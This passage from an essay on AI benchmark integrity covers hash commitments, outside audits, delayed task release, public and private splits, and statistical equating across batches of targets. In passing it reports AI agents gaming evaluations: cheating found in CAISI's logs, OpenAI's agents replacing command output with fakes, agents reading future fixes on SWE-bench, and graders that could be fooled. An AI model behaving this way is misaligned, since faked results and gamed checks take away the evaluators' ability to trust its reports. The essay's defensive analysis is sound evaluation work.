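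If outsiders could guess the contents, the evaluators should add a long random string, called a salt, before hashing. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes this for AI judges, with each judge submitting a hash of its score and a salt before it is shown which model wrote the answer. Without the salt, anyone could find the score by hashing every whole number from 0 to 100. In the paper's pilot of 58 questions, some judges changed their scores when shown the model's name, mainly on political questions. Some of these differences may be chance, because the pilot compared many pairs of judge and model, but a judge deciding which flaw an agent exploited does not need the agent's name anyway.

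Anthropic runs a large ledger of this kind for vulnerabilities that its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it held 7,349 hashes. Anthropic reveals the project and type of bug only when the disclosure window closes, and a withdrawn entry keeps its hash. The weak point is the date, which Anthropic takes from its own records and which can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash. To prove when it made a commitment, an evaluator needs a dated copy that someone else holds, or a public ledger like the one Pardasani and Singh propose.

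For a security test, the hash should cover everything the evaluators could change after seeing the results: the full list of targets, the grader, the time limit and the number of attempts. Otherwise they could commit to 100 targets and report the best 20. CAISI states that it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. A published hash would let readers check such a statement.

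A matching hash shows that the evaluators have not altered the tasks since publishing the hash. It doesn't show that the agent faced those tasks, that the flaws worked or that nobody leaked them. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes that the owner of a private benchmark supply a zero-knowledge proof that the evaluation used the committed set. Such a proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests sharing the hash of a private dataset so that others can compare two models on that dataset. Both proposals concern models run on a fixed dataset. Proving the same thing about an agent that spends 15 hours on a simulated network would probably be much harder.

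Nobody can check a hash once the last copy of the hashed files has been deleted. Rebuilding the target may not help, since a single changed timestamp produces a different hash. It is safer to hash the source files and the seed, and to keep both in the archive.

### Letting an outsider in

An outside reviewer can check things that a hash can't, such as whether a flaw was real. Anthropic pays for this kind of check on the vulnerabilities in its ledger. By November 2026, six security firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. This is good evidence about the findings they reviewed, but the rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because Anthropic hired the firms and gives priority to the most severe findings.

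For a deleted target, the reviewer could rebuild a few shops from the archive, run the reference exploit, read some transcripts and recompute the score. The reviewer should pick the transcripts at random. If 5% of the successes were illegitimate, a random sample of 60 transcripts of successes would include at least one illegitimate success about 95% of the time.

Reviewers can also use old records to investigate questions that nobody asked when the test took place. CAISI found its cases of cheating in logs collected for other purposes. A reviewer still has to trust that the records are complete and genuine, and OpenAI's agents have replaced some of their command output with fakes. Monitoring from outside the agent's environment produces a log that is harder for the agent to alter, though the evaluators could still withhold part of it. Abdelnabi and colleagues also propose that the log track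 how the agent uses each piece of information from external sources.

### Releasing tasks after retirement

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how a delayed release can work in mathematics. In early February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished research. They posted the answers in encrypted form and set 13 February as the release date. The answers stayed locked while people tried the questions, unlike those of BrowseComp, whose decryption key was in its public code. Posting the encrypted answers also committed the mathematicians to them in advance, much as posting a hash would.

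Abouzaid and colleagues accept that they can't reuse their questions, but point out that everyone can now examine them. The main benefit of release is that outsiders can find an ambiguous task or a faulty grader, and can judge whether the test measured what its makers said it did. Outsiders still have to trust that nothing leaked before the release. Abouzaid and colleagues had tried their questions on commercial models with data sharing turned off, but Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

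Security evaluators may have to wait longer, since a transcript that contains a zero-day has to stay private until users can install a fix.

Developers can also learn from released tasks what the next ones will look like. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that a developer can generate huge numbers of tasks in the style of a public set and train on them. The foundation believes this happened, by accident or design, with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' code for colours in its reasoning even though the prompt had not mentioned it. Evaluators who release their old web shops should therefore change more than the business and the names in the new ones.

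### A small public set and a larger private one

*ARC-AGI-3* consists of 135 puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. Anyone can inspect the format through the 25 public games, but the ARC Prize Foundation won't report scores on them. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves. The foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test models through their developers' servers, and accepts a small risk that the games will leak. It shares the remaining 55 with very few partners.

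Readers can therefore inspect one set of games but have to trust the scores from another. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, a catalogue entry for the benchmark, notes that results for individual games are available only for the public set. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from the semi-private games but links to replays of the public ones.

If the public and private sets match in kind and difficulty, a lower private score suggests that the model trained on the public tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) used 100 semi-private tasks alongside 400 public ones to check for this. But matching sets also make training on lookalike tasks more effective. *ARC-AGI-3* made the public games easier than the private ones and different from them, so a gap between the two scores no longer indicates overfitting.

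CAISI's results show how hard it is to interpret a gap between public and non-public test scores. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's non-public test of moving programs between languages, they scored 44% and 78%. DeepSeek's larger drop may mean that it had memorised the public test, or that PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% and 41%, almost the same pattern as DeepSeek, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

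### When the new targets may be easier

Replacing targets makes it harder to tell whether models are improving. Suppose one model solves 12 of 20 targets, and a later model solves 15 of 20 different ones. The rates are 60% and 75%, a difference of 15 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.146,

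or about 15 points. A 95% interval runs from roughly −14 to +44 points, so the data are compatible with no improvement at all. This calculation also assumes that the two batches are equally difficult.

That assumption can fail badly. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports how these estimates changed when METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation. The estimated time for this task length to double, based on the trend since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

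No constant correction would fix this. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the two versions using seven models measured on both. If one model's horizon was twice another's on the old scale, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. Seven models are too few to estimate this stretch precisely. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 shared models if the noise and the range of scores stayed the same.

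Running both models on one fresh batch, as OpenAI did with Astra and Sol, removes the problem of unequal batches. Suppose that both solve 11 of the 20 new targets, only the later model solves 4, only the earlier one solves 1, and neither solves the other 4. The scores are again 12 and 15. But now only the five targets on which the models disagree affect the comparison, and the standard error is

√(5 − 3² / 20) / 20 ≈ 0.107,

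or about 11 points. The result is still inconclusive, because 20 targets are too few. To bring the standard error down to 5 points at the same rates, the evaluators would need about 91 shared targets, compared with about 171 in each of two separate batches.

The older model has to still be available. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. The software around the models should also stay the same. When METR changed its testing software, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower on the same tasks.

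### Anchors and equating

An older model that has attempted both batches can also put them on one scale. *Equating* is the statistical adjustment that makes scores from different versions of a test comparable. CAISI uses a simple form of item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the chance that a model solves a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. Suppose the older model solves 60% of the old batch and 70% of the new one, and the targets within each batch are equally difficult. Its log odds of success, ln(P / (1 − P)), rise from 0.41 to 0.85, so the new batch is easier by 0.44. The later model's 75% on the new batch corresponds to log odds of 1.10. Subtracting 0.44 leaves 0.66, which corresponds to a success rate of about 66% on the old batch. The improvement is then 6 points instead of 15, though with 20 targets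 per batch every one of these figures is very uncertain.

The older model is an *anchor*, a reference point that two tests share. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that anchors can be shared test-takers or shared tasks, and that models are convenient test-takers because they don't tire or improve with practice. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the May 2024 version of GPT-4o helps link tests from 2024 to 2026 because it has scores from across that period.

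School testing relies on common tasks to compare cycles, since last cycle's pupils have grown up and can't be tested again at the same age. TIMSS tests mathematics and science in many countries every four years. Aldrich, Bookbinder and Khorramdel (2024), in *Developing the TIMSS Mathematics and Science Achievement Instruments*, quote a maxim of the field, "If you want to measure change, do not change the measure." Each round combines new questions with questions from the previous two rounds that TIMSS has kept confidential. TIMSS's *Achievement Scaling Implementation* (2024) reports that in 2023, six of the 14 blocks of questions in each subject and grade were new and eight came from 2019.

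Evaluators could do the same with seeded targets, for example by carrying 8 of 20 web shops into the next round. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose a similar mix of stable tasks, for comparison over time, and live tasks, drawn from recent vulnerabilities.

Anchors have to be reused, and every use risks exposing them. If an anchor leaks, the later model does too well on it, so the new targets look harder than they are and the adjustment exaggerates progress. TIMSS (2025) checks whether its repeated questions behave differently from one round to the next. Evaluators could likewise drop an anchor that suddenly becomes easy while the others don't. This comparison would miss a leak of all the anchors at once.

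An open-weight model that the evaluators run themselves avoids most of these problems. Its weights don't change, so it can't learn the anchors between rounds, no developer can withdraw it, and its transcripts don't have to be sent to its developer. But it has to be good enough to solve some of the targets. If it fails every target in both batches, its results don't show which batch is harder.

Any single scale also assumes that targets rank models in roughly the same order. Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* gives a small counterexample from a Stanford course project. In a web application with 11 known flaws, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 and Claude Haiku found 7. In a simulated water-treatment plant with 10 known flaws, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 2 and Claude Haiku found 8. An anchor set of only web shops would have put the two models close together and missed their difference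 on the water-treatment plant.

Evaluators can publish a table of which model solved which numbered target, which helps others check an adjustment without revealing any targets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used average scores because many benchmarks don't release results for each question. Outsiders can't tell from averages alone whether one anchor has drifted.

### Open or closed benchmarks

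The best argument for open benchmarks is that outside users find errors, whereas a fault in a fully closed test may last until its owner notices it. Users of SWE-bench Verified reported that agents could read future fixes in the version history, and CAISI then searched its own logs for the same behaviour. CVE-Bench's developers closed loopholes in their grader, and CAISI planned to adopt the repairs for its non-public version.

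Openness also lets people outside the large companies take part. Daniel Spielman, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, told Scientific American that almost all papers about using language models come from the companies that make them, which "comes across as a bit of an advertisement". In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) warns that making closed evaluations mandatory could hold back development and erode trust. He proposes publishing questions on sensitive subjects along with hashes of the answers, so that anyone can run the test without seeing the solutions. A long random flag suits this scheme because an agent can't find it by checking guesses against the hash. But the target would be public, so anyone could study its flaw in advance.

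François Chollet, Mike Knoop and Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation favour private sets for official scores, arguing that nobody can ensure that a system's designers did not use public tasks. *TRUCE* also recommends keeping benchmarks private from the models, but with auditors able to check them.

The case for keeping a seeded target secret is stronger than usual while the target is in use, because a public write-up would let an agent recall the flaws instead of discovering them. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the scoring rules, the checks on each flaw and the retired targets. Evaluators can publish these and still keep the current flaws secret, although detailed rules may help an agent fool the grader.

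An interested party may have access to a test that is closed to everyone else. Abouzaid and colleagues note that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mostly private mathematics benchmark, and has access to some of its problems and solutions. An evaluator who keeps a test secret should therefore at least publish who paid for it and who has seen the answers.
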